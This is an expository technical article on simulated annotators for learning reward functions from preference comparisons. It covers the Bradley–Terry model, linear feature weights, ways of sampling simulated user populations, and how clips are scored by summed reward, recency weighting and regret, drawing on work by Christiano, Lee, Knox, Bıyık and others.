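# Simulated annotators for learning reward functions from preference comparisons

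## Learning a reward function from comparisons, and why the annotator is simulated

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward function assigns this number to states and actions. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and training adjusts it to make the return, the sum of the rewards the agent collects, as large as possible. A programmer usually writes the reward function by hand.

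Writing a reward function by hand can be very hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write either task as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often leads to behaviour that scores well without doing the job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Yet a person who could not write the formula can usually watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based reinforcement learning relies on this ability. A person compares behaviours, and a program looks for a reward function that scores the preferred ones higher.

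Much of the research on this method uses a formula, called a simulated annotator, instead of a person to compare behaviours. The formula scores both behaviours with a reward function that the experimenter knows and the learner does not (the hidden reward), then returns a choice. Other names for it are scripted teacher and synthetic labeller, and it is called an oracle when it always picks the higher score.

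### The learning loop

Annotators usually judge clips, which are short stretches of states and actions, rather than whole episodes of behaviour. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, clips lasted one to two seconds. In a preference query, the annotator sees two clips, A and B, and judges which is better. The program stores the answer as a preference label, a pair of numbers that add up to one: (1, 0) if the annotator prefers A, (0, 1) if the annotator prefers B, and (0.5, 0.5) if the annotator judges them equally good. If the annotator cannot compare the clips, the program discards the query.

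One round of training then goes as follows.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records what happens.
2. The program cuts the recording into clips and chooses pairs to ask about. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models to different random samples of the labels and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.
3. The annotator answers, and the labels go into a database.
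4. The program refits the reward model, its running estimate of the hidden reward, to all the labels collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards that the reward model predicts. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and the round starts again.

In practice these steps run side by side and repeat. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the labels at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy drifted into behaviour that the early clips had never shown. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. An annotator therefore has to be available throughout training to answer questions that nobody could have listed in advance.

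### From answers to a reward function

Step 4 needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and answers, which are choices. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\hat R(A)$ be the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts over the steps of clip A. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers A to B is

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}.$$

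The probability given by the formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50 per cent when the sums are equal and approaches 100 per cent as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points determines the estimated chance that one player beats the other.

Refitting means changing the reward model so that the answers actually received become more probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labels $(\mu_A, \mu_B)$ in the database:

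$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \ln \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln \hat P(B \succ A) \,\right].$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that A is better is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The next step depends on the annotator's answer.

| Answer | Loss | Effect of refitting on the difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|
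| A is better | 0.31 | widens it |
| Equally good | 0.81 | shrinks it towards zero |
| B is better | 1.31 | shrinks it, and in time reverses it |

The strength of the push equals the gap between the prediction and the label. It is 0.27 when the annotator confirms the prediction and 0.73 when the annotator contradicts it, so surprising answers change the reward model most. Since the formula uses only differences in reward, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction for clips of equal length. The labels therefore can't determine that constant, so Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread.

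The formula is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, which explains why choices between similar items are inconsistent. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Later that decade, work by Roger Shepard and R. Duncan Luce gave psychology and economics a more general rule of the same kind. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Akrour's group and Cheng's group independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In the robotics paper *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had the program construct its own queries so that each answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. They tested this on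 simulated driving and then with real users. The same year, Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks, training agents on Atari games and simulated robots, partly with paid contractors and partly with a scripted annotator that never erred.

### Why researchers simulate the annotator

A single training run with human annotators is affordable. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues typically answered a query in three to five seconds and spent between thirty minutes and five hours on a run. The team estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

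Research takes many training runs, however. To learn which parts of their method mattered, Christiano and colleagues altered it in six ways and trained each variant five times with 700 labels. One robot task therefore needed 21,000 labels, or roughly 18 to 29 hours of uninterrupted answering at the contractors' pace. The team used simulated labels for these runs. Some designs need even more labels. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) labels every possible pair from sets of up to 324 trajectories, which makes 52,326 pairs for the largest set, and generates the labels automatically for scalability and reproducibility. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) calls simulated labelling the standard approach and attributes it to the cost of experiments on people.

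Besides costing less, simulated annotators make experiments easier to reproduce. In the robot experiments of 2017, each curve for simulated labels averages five runs, while each curve for human labels shows one. An author labelled two of the robots because time was short, and progress on a third, the one-legged Hopper, was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule. Simulated labelling avoids such scheduling irregularities. Two laboratories that use the same hidden reward and settings can attribute any difference in results to their algorithms and to chance, and they can reduce the effect of chance by repeating runs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares each of its algorithms with and without active choice of queries, on 12 tasks and from 12 random starting points, for a total of 288 runs per algorithm.

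The strongest reason to simulate the annotator is that researchers can then measure success. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*, a benchmark built around simulated annotators, that researchers cannot access a real person's reward function. They can ask the person more questions or show them the finished behaviour, but they cannot compute how far the learned reward is from the right one. Christiano and colleagues had this problem when they taught the Hopper to do backflips from 900 human answers. No reward function for backflips existed, so their evidence of success was a video. With a simulated annotator, researchers know the right reward function. In the experiments in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), the same reward function generates the artificial labels, is hidden from the learner during training,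 and then scores the resulting policy.

In many standard tasks the episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn that falling is bad even when the reward is hidden. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these endings and added a penalty to the hidden reward instead, so that the agent could learn about falling only from the annotator's answers.

### Two measures of success

One common measure looks at behaviour. The experimenter trains one agent on the preference labels and another directly on the hidden reward, and then scores both with the hidden reward. Lee and colleagues report the ratio:

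$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on preferences}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the hidden reward}}.$$

If the first agent collects 600 and the second 800, the normalised return is 0.75. The second agent is only a reference point, so the ratio can exceed 1. With 1,400 simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest this may be because the learned reward also credited the steps that usually lead up to success. The ratio makes sense only where returns are positive; with a reward of minus one per step, a worse agent would get a higher ratio. For tasks that an agent either completes or fails, Lee and colleagues use the success rate.

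The other measure compares the reward functions themselves, and it requires that both have the same simple form. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, divide learned reward functions into linear and non-linear ones. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory such as a car's speed or its distance from the centre of the lane. The hidden reward is then a list of weights $w$, and learning produces an estimate $\hat w$. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, draw the true weights at random and report the alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

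$$m = \frac{w \cdot \hat w}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \hat w \rVert}.$$

True weights of (3, 4) and learned weights of (4, 3) give $m = 24/25 = 0.96$. Learned weights of (6, 8) give $m = 1$, although they are twice as large as the true ones. The measure ignores size because doubling all the weights leaves the order of any two trajectories unchanged.

Alignment takes much less computation because it needs no trained policy, but it does not apply to a neural network, whose parameters have no counterparts in the hidden reward. The two measures can also disagree, because a small error in the weights may change which of two very different behaviours is best, while a large error may leave the best behaviour the same. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for this kind of learning, therefore distinguishes methods for recovering the reward function from methods for finding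 only the best trajectory; the latter need less data.

### Two jobs for one formula

Papers in this literature use the Bradley–Terry model in two ways and do not always distinguish them. One use is to generate labels. The experimenter puts the hidden reward into the formula, obtains a probability of, say, 0.73 that A is better, and draws a random answer with that probability. Knox and colleagues call a choice formula used this way a preference generator. The other use is as the learner's assumption about how the labels were produced, as in the cross-entropy loss above. There the formula contains the learned reward instead of the hidden one and generates no labels. The workflow diagram of Bıyık and colleagues has one box for the actual human, who answers the queries and whom a simulated annotator would replace, and another for the assumed human model, which the program uses to interpret the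 answers.

The two formulas need not match. In the 2017 experiments, the scripted annotator always chose the clip with the higher hidden reward. Christiano and colleagues had designed the learner's formula for people, who make some mistakes however obvious the choice, so it allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the answer was a coin toss. The predicted probability of an answer therefore never exceeded 95 per cent. Lee and colleagues created a mismatch on purpose. Their annotator can answer at random to an adjustable degree, give more weight to the end of a clip, reverse its answer by accident, declare a tie or skip the query. Their learners always use the plain Bradley–Terry formula and receive no information about which settings are in force.

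Even a mismatch that seems harmless between the annotator and the learner's model of it affects what the learner can recover. When labels contain no errors and a reward model already ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its rewards still lowers the loss. The loss per label is 0.31 at a reward difference of 1, 0.13 at 2, and 0.02 at 4. The labels don't limit this growth, because an error-free annotator gives the same answer whether A is slightly better or far better. Labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model do reflect the size of the difference, because the annotator contradicts itself more often on close pairs. Knox and colleagues proved a related result for annotators that judge clips by summed reward. If such an annotator makes no errors, even unlimited labels do not guarantee that the learned reward function has the same best policies as the hidden one.

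Other experiments use the same formula to generate the annotator's answers and to fit the reward function. According to Christiano and colleagues, an earlier study by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) did this. Bıyık and Sadigh's convergence guarantee similarly assumes, among other conditions, that the errors in the annotator's answers follow the learner's own formula. Results of this kind establish that a method works when its assumption is true, but labels generated from that assumption cannot show whether people satisfy it.

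## Where the simulated annotator's preferences come from: features, weights and task scores

The experimenter must give a simulated annotator a hidden reward before it can answer queries. In control tasks, such as driving a car or moving a robot arm, this reward usually comes from one of two sources. Robotics researchers tend to write a short list of features and give each a weight, while researchers who train neural networks on benchmark tasks tend to reuse the reward function that came with the task.

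### A weighted sum of features

If a task has $d$ features, clip A becomes a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(A)$, and its score is

$$R(A) = w \cdot \phi(A) = w_1\phi_1(A) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(A).$$

Everyone shares the same task features, but each person has their own weights for them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. People may disagree about how fast it should move and how far it should stay from obstacles. In a linear model, these disagreements are differences in the weights, so a simulated person is a list of $d$ weights.

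Bıyık and Sadigh wrote four features for each of two tasks, driving and tossing. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), Biyik, Anari and Sadigh later added a reaching task for a robot arm.

| Task | Features |
|---|---|
| Driving near another car | distance to the closest lane; speed; heading angle; distance to the other car |
| Tossing an object towards two baskets | maximum horizontal range; maximum altitude; total rotation; final distance to the closest basket |
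| Reaching for a block | average distance to the block; final distance to the block; average distance to the table; average distance to an obstacle |

A feature can summarise a clip in any way the designer likes. Final distance depends only on the last moment, maximum altitude depends only on the highest point, and other features average over the whole clip.

In the APReL software library, the researcher supplies a simulated environment and a function that turns any sequence of states and actions into a list of features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the library learns the weights. Bıyık and colleagues describe this linearity as a common assumption that keeps the computation tractable, since the library has to maintain a probability distribution over all the rewards the person might have. The model of how a person answers is separate and replaceable, and the researcher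 can fix any of its parameters or let the library learn them.

### The running example

Take a driving task with two features, speed and clearance (the distance to the other car), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The annotator's weights are (0.6, 0.8), so clearance matters somewhat more than speed. In clip A the car drives fast and passes fairly close to the other car, with features (1.0, 0.5). In clip B it drives more slowly and keeps its distance, with features (0.5, 1.0). The scores are

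$$R(A) = 0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.0, \qquad R(B) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1.0 = 1.1,$$

and an error-free annotator picks B. These two clips and these weights are the running example.

Only the difference between the two feature lists affects the answer:

$$R(A) - R(B) = w \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B)) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.1.$$

Two clips with features (0.6, 0.0) and (0.1, 0.5) score only 0.36 and 0.46, but their features differ by the same amounts as those of A and B, so the reward gap and the answer stay the same. A feature with the same value in both clips does not affect the gap, so the answer contains no information about its weight.

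Swapping the weights to (0.8, 0.6) gives clip A a score of 1.1 and clip B 1.0, which reverses the preference. For this pair, the answer depends only on which weight is larger, so one error-free answer rules out half of all possible weight lists. Pairs that differ in other ways divide the possible weight lists along a different line.

### Scaling the features and drawing a population

Weights express importance only if the features have comparable ranges. If clearance ran from 0 to 100 and speed from 0 to 1, the weights (0.6, 0.8) would describe an annotator who hardly cared about speed. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, avoid this problem by min–max normalisation. They generate 10,000 states of a robot arm above a table, find the smallest and largest value of each feature, and rescale:

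$$\phi_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{\phi - \phi_{\min}}{\phi_{\max} - \phi_{\min}}.$$

Creating a new simulated user then requires only a new list of weights. Biyik and colleagues generated 100 random lists for each task and had an error-free annotator answer 60 queries with each list, or 90 in a spacecraft-landing task with more features. They tested every method for choosing queries on the same 100 users, so they could compare the methods user by user.

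Because the size of the weights does not affect error-free answers, the learner in these experiments considers only weight lists with a Euclidean length of 1 or less. To sample users without favouring any direction, an experimenter can draw each weight from a normal distribution and divide the list by its Euclidean length. Each user's weights then lie on the unit sphere, like (0.6, 0.8) in two dimensions. Length matters once the annotator makes errors that depend on the reward gap, because doubling the weights then has the same effect as doubling the rationality coefficient.

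Forsey-Smerek and colleagues take the weights from a grid instead of drawing them at random. Each of three features gets a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which makes $5^3 = 125$ possible users per environment. These users have only 98 different rankings, because one has three zero weights and is indifferent to everything, and another 26 have exactly twice the weights of some other user and so rank all options the same way. The users with doubled weights answer more consistently, though. With the rationality coefficient of 20 used in these experiments, a user for whom two options differ in reward by 0.05 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and the user with doubled weights picks it 88 per cent of the time.

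Random weights can produce a population quite unlike a real one. If the weights are drawn from the whole sphere, positive and negative values are equally common, and only one simulated driver in sixteen has the sensible sign on all four driving features. The rest have at least one sign reversed, so they may prefer leaving the lane, for instance, or getting close to the other car. Bıyık and Sadigh also collected 150 answers per task from each of ten people, and in the driving task eight of the ten ended up with similar weights. Of the other two, one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and one saw some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The instructions asked for safe and efficient driving, which probably explains part of the agreement. In the tossing task, where people could aim for either basket, their preferences split into four groups.

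A varied population helps check whether a method can recover many different reward functions. But results averaged over it are a poor guide to how many questions the method would need with ordinary drivers, who mostly want similar things.

### The reward that comes with the task

Benchmark tasks for reinforcement learning come with a hand-written reward function, which the experimenter can use as the hidden reward. In Half-Cheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot runs, the reward at each step is the forward speed minus a small penalty for large motor commands. In an Atari game, the reward is the change in score. Christiano et al. and Lee et al. both built their annotators this way.

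A hand-written reward can multiply scores instead of taking a weighted sum. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control tasks, the reward for walking is a score for standing upright multiplied by a score for moving forward, so a robot that slides along on its back earns little, however fast it goes.

Using the task's own reward saves the experimenter from inventing preferences, but a task usually has only one reward, so there is only one annotator and no population of users to average over. The programmer also wrote that reward to train an agent, not to describe what an onlooker would like. For example, the Half-Cheetah reward penalises motor commands, which a person watching a video cannot see.

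The environment does not determine where the simulated annotator's preferences come from. Lunar Lander (the spacecraft task) and Swimmer both have built-in rewards, but Bıyık and Sadigh instead wrote features for them, such as final heading angle and flight duration, which let them simulate users with different preferences.

### Features that depend on context

In the running example, a unit of clearance is always worth the same, but in practice its value often depends on the situation. A robot arm should keep away from a hot stove, but its distance from a cold one hardly matters. A fixed weight on distance cannot express this, and using a separate weight for each temperature would treat one preference for safety as many unrelated ones.

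Forsey-Smerek and colleagues leave the weights alone and change the feature. Their calibrated feature takes the ordinary feature value and the surrounding state and returns a new value between 0 and 1. For distance $d$ from the stove and stove heat $h$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated annotator uses

$$\phi'(d, h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = 0, \\ (d+1)^2 + 2(h-1)^2 - 3 & \text{if } h > 0, \end{cases}$$

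and raises results below 0 to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. At a distance of 0.8 the feature is 1 when the stove is off, 0.74 at half heat and 0.24 at full heat. At a distance of 0.5 it falls from 1 to 0 by half heat. The hidden reward is still a weighted sum, but of calibrated features, so the 125 weightings apply as before.

A study with twelve people supports the idea that context matters. Each participant answered 100 questions about a robot carrying a utensil near a person and 100 about a robot carrying a utensil near a stove. The participants then rated four unlabelled versions of each distance feature: the ordinary one and three calibrated ones, trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated every calibrated version as a significantly better match to their preferences than the ordinary feature. The ratings are subjective, and the participants had just spent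 the session thinking about context, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other settings.

The simulated users all use the same hand-written function for the effect of heat and differ only in their weights, but the study found that real people disagreed about the function itself. For distance from the person, six participants shared a general pattern and the other six followed five different ones. For distance from the stove, seven shared a pattern and five had variants of their own.

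### Features the annotator does not attend to

People can also care about a feature and overlook it while comparing two clips. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, represent this with a separate rationality coefficient $\beta_l$ for each feature $l$, which can change from one query to the next:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, (\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B))\right)}.$$

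A coefficient of zero removes the feature's effect on the choice. In the running example, this reverses the answer even though the weights stay at (0.6, 0.8). In the table, each feature the annotator attends to has a coefficient of 10.

| Annotator attends to | Reward gap from those features | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and clearance | −0.1 | 27% |
| Speed only | 0.3 | 95% |
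| Clearance only | −0.4 | 2% |

The formula contains only the product of $\beta_l$ and $w_l$, so a learner cannot tell from the answers alone whether an annotator overlooks clearance or doesn't care about it. Merker and colleagues address this by having the robot name the features it needs help with. The learner then assumes that the person attends only to those features.

In simulation the assumption holds by construction, and its effects were mixed. The simulated human first gave demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then answered queries. When the explanation directed attention only to the neglected features, a standard learner levelled off at a lower reward than it reached without explanations. Those answers contained no information about how to balance the neglected features against the rest.

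With twelve real participants, explanations significantly improved the reward recovered after ten queries, even when the learner did not use Merker and colleagues' improved starting estimate. The study ended after those ten queries, so it cannot show whether people's answers would lead to the same plateau. People may also not ignore features as completely as the formula does. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues note that a softer model of attention would be easy to simulate but hard to validate with people.

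### When the feature list is wrong

All these refinements assume that the list contains everything the person cares about. Suppose the passenger in the running example also values a smooth ride, with a weight of 0.5, and that clip A scores 1.0 for smoothness and clip B 0.5. The totals are now 1.5 for A and 1.35 for B, so the passenger chooses A. A learner whose list has only speed and clearance can explain this choice only by giving speed the larger weight, even though the passenger gives more weight to clearance.

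Such an error is systematic, so a passenger who compares the same clips a hundred times will answer A every time. Over many different clips, the effect depends on how the missing feature relates to the listed ones. If fast driving is usually rough, the learned weight on speed will be too low because it includes part of the passenger's dislike of rough rides, and more labels of the same kind will not correct it. If smoothness is unrelated to speed and clearance, its effect looks like random error. Two pairs of clips can then have the same differences in speed and clearance but get opposite answers, which no weights on those two features can explain. Merker and colleagues point to work by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues from 2018 and 2020 that uses this kind of misfit as a warning. The robot estimates how well its possible reward functions explain the human input and flags what they cannot explain.

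The simulations of Bıyık and Sadigh, and of Merker and colleagues, give the annotator and the learner the same list of features, so they do not test what happens when the learner's list lacks a feature the annotator uses. Merker and colleagues do test the reverse case, in which the list includes irrelevant features. Their coffee-carrying robot has four relevant features and four distractors (the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker), whose true weights are all zero. The learner can give an irrelevant feature a weight of zero, but it has no weight to adjust for a missing feature.

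Feature lists can also fall short in less obvious ways. None of the four tossing features records which basket the object lands in, although the ten participants disagreed about that. A preference for the far basket has to be expressed indirectly, through the weight on horizontal range. In a kitchen demonstration by Merker and colleagues, the stove feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well. The methods differed widely in hidden reward, but some of their movements looked much more alike, so the hidden reward in this demonstration was only a rough proxy for an onlooker's judgement.

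A linear reward also assumes that features contribute additively. It always favours either more speed or less, depending on the sign of the weight, so it cannot describe a passenger who prefers 60 km/h to both 40 and 80. The weights (0.6, 0.8) also fix how much extra speed makes up for a given loss of clearance, even when the cars are about to touch. A designer can often fix such problems by replacing speed with the distance from a preferred speed, or clearance with a feature that drops sharply as clearance approaches zero. The calibrated stove feature is a fix of this kind, and it requires someone to know or learn how the features interact.

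Biyik and colleagues rely on additivity when they collect clips. They built 500,000 queries per task from random actions and argued that the clips need not include successful behaviour, since comparisons between poor clips are enough if they cover the range of the features. That is true when the same weights apply to both good and poor behaviour. If people trade speed against clearance differently in good driving than in bad, weights learned from bad driving may not apply to good driving.

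### Learning the features as well

Bıyık and Sadigh said in 2018 that they planned to learn the features along with the weights. The 2024 paper still uses hand-written features and states the same plan, citing a method that Katz, Maleki and colleagues proposed in 2021.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learn part of each feature. They show a person two states and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. They train a small neural network on the answers to produce a calibrated feature, then learn the weights from ordinary preference queries. In simulation, the method needed about a tenth as many preference queries as neural networks that learned a shared representation from preferences, and it was up to 15 per cent more accurate after five to ten queries. However, the simulated annotator's preferences came from a weighted sum of calibrated features,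 which is exactly the structure the method assumes. The method also needs a person to name the basic features first, and in tests where the stove's heat varied continuously, it sometimes failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) replaces the weighted sum with a tree of yes-or-no rules about the features, because linear models have "very limited expressivity". In the running example, the first rule might assign a low reward at any speed if clearance is below 0.2, so that speed affects the reward only above that threshold. A tree can therefore represent interactions between features, though it cannot make up for features that nobody measured. The program adds the rule that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences, then prunes rules that contribute little. In simulated aircraft-handling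 tasks, trees with about 20 end points performed broadly as well as neural networks, and people could still read them.

Neural networks that work from raw states, like those of Christiano and colleagues, need no feature list, though they usually need more labels. These changes make the learner more flexible, but the simulated annotator still has a hidden reward that an experimenter wrote. To simulate a person with an unforeseen concern, the experimenter has to create a mismatch between the annotator and the learner on purpose, for example by giving the annotator three features and the learner two.

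## How a clip is scored: summed reward, recency and regret

A benchmark's reward function gives a number for every step, but a simulated annotator compares whole clips, so it must reduce each clip to one score. Designers who write their own features choose how to do this when they decide how each feature summarises a clip. A step-by-step reward needs a separate rule, which can change the labels as much as any errors the experimenter adds. Two error-free annotators with the same hidden reward can prefer different clips in the same pair because they use different scoring rules.

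### Partial return and recency

Most annotators use the partial return, the plain sum of the rewards in a clip of $H$ steps:

$$R(A) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H.$$

Every step counts equally, and nothing before or after the clip counts at all.

A person who has just watched a clip may remember the end better than the beginning. The benchmark annotator of Lee and colleagues can imitate this with a recency weight, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{H-t}$:

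$$R_\gamma(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t.$$

The last step has a weight of 1, the step before it a weight of $\gamma$, and so on back to the start. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the partial return again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the early steps of a 50-step clip have almost no weight.

| Steps | Share of total weight, partial return | Share of total weight, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20% | 1% |
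| 11–25 | 30% | 6% |
| 26–40 | 30% | 28% |
| 41–50 | 20% | 65% |

The first step has a weight of $0.9^{49}$, or 0.0057, so its reward would have to be about 175 times as large as the last step's to have the same effect. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it runs and nothing otherwise. One robot runs for 40 steps and then falls, while another lies on the ground for 40 steps and runs for the last 10. Their partial returns are 40 and 10, but their recency-weighted scores are 3.4 and 6.5, so the preference switches to the second robot.

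Recency weighting also makes a noisy annotator's answers less consistent, because the 50 weights add up to only 9.9. If clip A earns 0.1 more than clip B at every step, their scores differ by 5 under the partial return and by about 1 under recency weighting. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the annotator picks A 99 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second. An experimenter who wants to study recency alone has to scale the weighted scores back up.

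The symbol $\gamma$ more often stands for a discount factor, which works in the opposite direction. In the discounted partial return that Knox and colleagues define, the first step has a weight of 1 and each later step has less weight than the one before. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fiftieth step has a weight of 0.0057.

### Regret

Neither sum accounts for where a clip leads. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move until it reaches its destination. A clip of two moves towards the destination and a clip of two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the annotator is indifferent between them, although most people would probably prefer the first. Knox and colleagues use an example like this to introduce a different score, the regret.

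Regret depends on the value of a state, $V^*(s)$, which is the highest return the agent can expect from that state onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_H$ is

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \left[\,R(A) + V^*(s_H)\,\right].$$

The term in brackets is the best total still possible after the moves in the clip, so regret measures how much those moves have cost. Suppose both vans start five moves from the destination, where the value is −5. The first ends three moves away and the second seven:

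$$\text{towards: } -5 - (-2 - 3) = 0, \qquad \text{away: } -5 - (-2 - 7) = 4.$$

A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of zero, and any mistake makes it positive. To generate labels, the annotator puts the negative of the regret into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the summed reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}.$$

The annotator now prefers the van that approaches its destination with a probability of 98 per cent instead of 50.

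Partial return and regret can also favour different clips. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has lost nothing yet, but the second has the lower regret.

Luck needs separate treatment, because the formula above would count an unlucky result as a mistake. For tasks that involve chance, Knox and colleagues judge each action by its expected result:

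$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t} \left[\, V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \,\right],$$

where $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. They describe an agent that can either play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble, with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth −0.5 on average if the prize is 9, and 0.5 if it is 11.

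| Clip | Partial return, prize 9 | Regret, prize 9 | Partial return, prize 11 | Regret, prize 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gambles and wins | 9 | 0.5 | 11 | 0 |
| Gambles and loses | −10 | 0.5 | −10 | 0 |

An error-free annotator that uses partial return gives the same ranking for both prizes, so its labels cannot show whether the gamble is worth taking. The regret annotator reverses its ranking when the prize passes 10. It is also indifferent between winning and losing the gamble, so it is a poor model of a person who judges clips by their results.

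Labels based on summed reward also cannot determine a constant added to every step, which matters in tasks that end on success. If the van earned 1 point per move instead of losing 1, it should avoid its destination forever, yet the summed-reward labels for clips of equal length would stay the same. Regret labels would change, because the best moves would be different. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret labels, with or without random error, are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the hidden one.

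They also tested both formulas with limited data. They generated 100 delivery tasks, used each formula to label pairs of three-move clips, and fitted a reward function to each set of labels using the formula that had produced it. At every number of labels tested, regret led to near-optimal behaviour in more tasks than the other formula did. This shows that regret labels are more informative when the learner interprets them correctly, but not that people label clips this way.

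### Which formula predicts people's answers

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50; either ended the episode. Each move subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, while a coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. Participants practised driving, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The team excluded "can't tell" answers and people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

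The team put the true reward into each formula, fitted one scaling factor, and measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out answers. Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well. The loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answer the person actually gave.

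A second analysis isolates the part of regret that partial return leaves out. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more (a rank correlation of about 0.3), so they did consider where the van ended up.

The choice of formula also affected how well a learner drove after training on the human answers. With about 90 training answers or fewer, the regret formula produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return formula, and with about 180 or more, both always did. But the team had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return learner, and without those pairs that learner did worse than a policy that moves at random.

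These results come from very short clips in a game where one later event, reaching the destination, is worth far more than anything else. Regret probably has less advantage over summed reward for long clips of a robot that earns reward steadily, since the sum then captures most of what matters. The participants had also learned the reward function before answering, whereas annotators usually have only a goal in mind.

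### Annotators who do not know the best behaviour

Regret is harder to compute than a sum because it requires the value of the best possible behaviour. For a small grid, the experimenter can calculate these values exactly. For a simulated robot, the experimenter can train an agent on the hidden reward and use its value estimates, though these may be inaccurate in situations the agent rarely encountered. The values are harder for the learner to compute because they change whenever its estimate of the reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximated them from a prepared set of policies, which made learning slower than with partial return.

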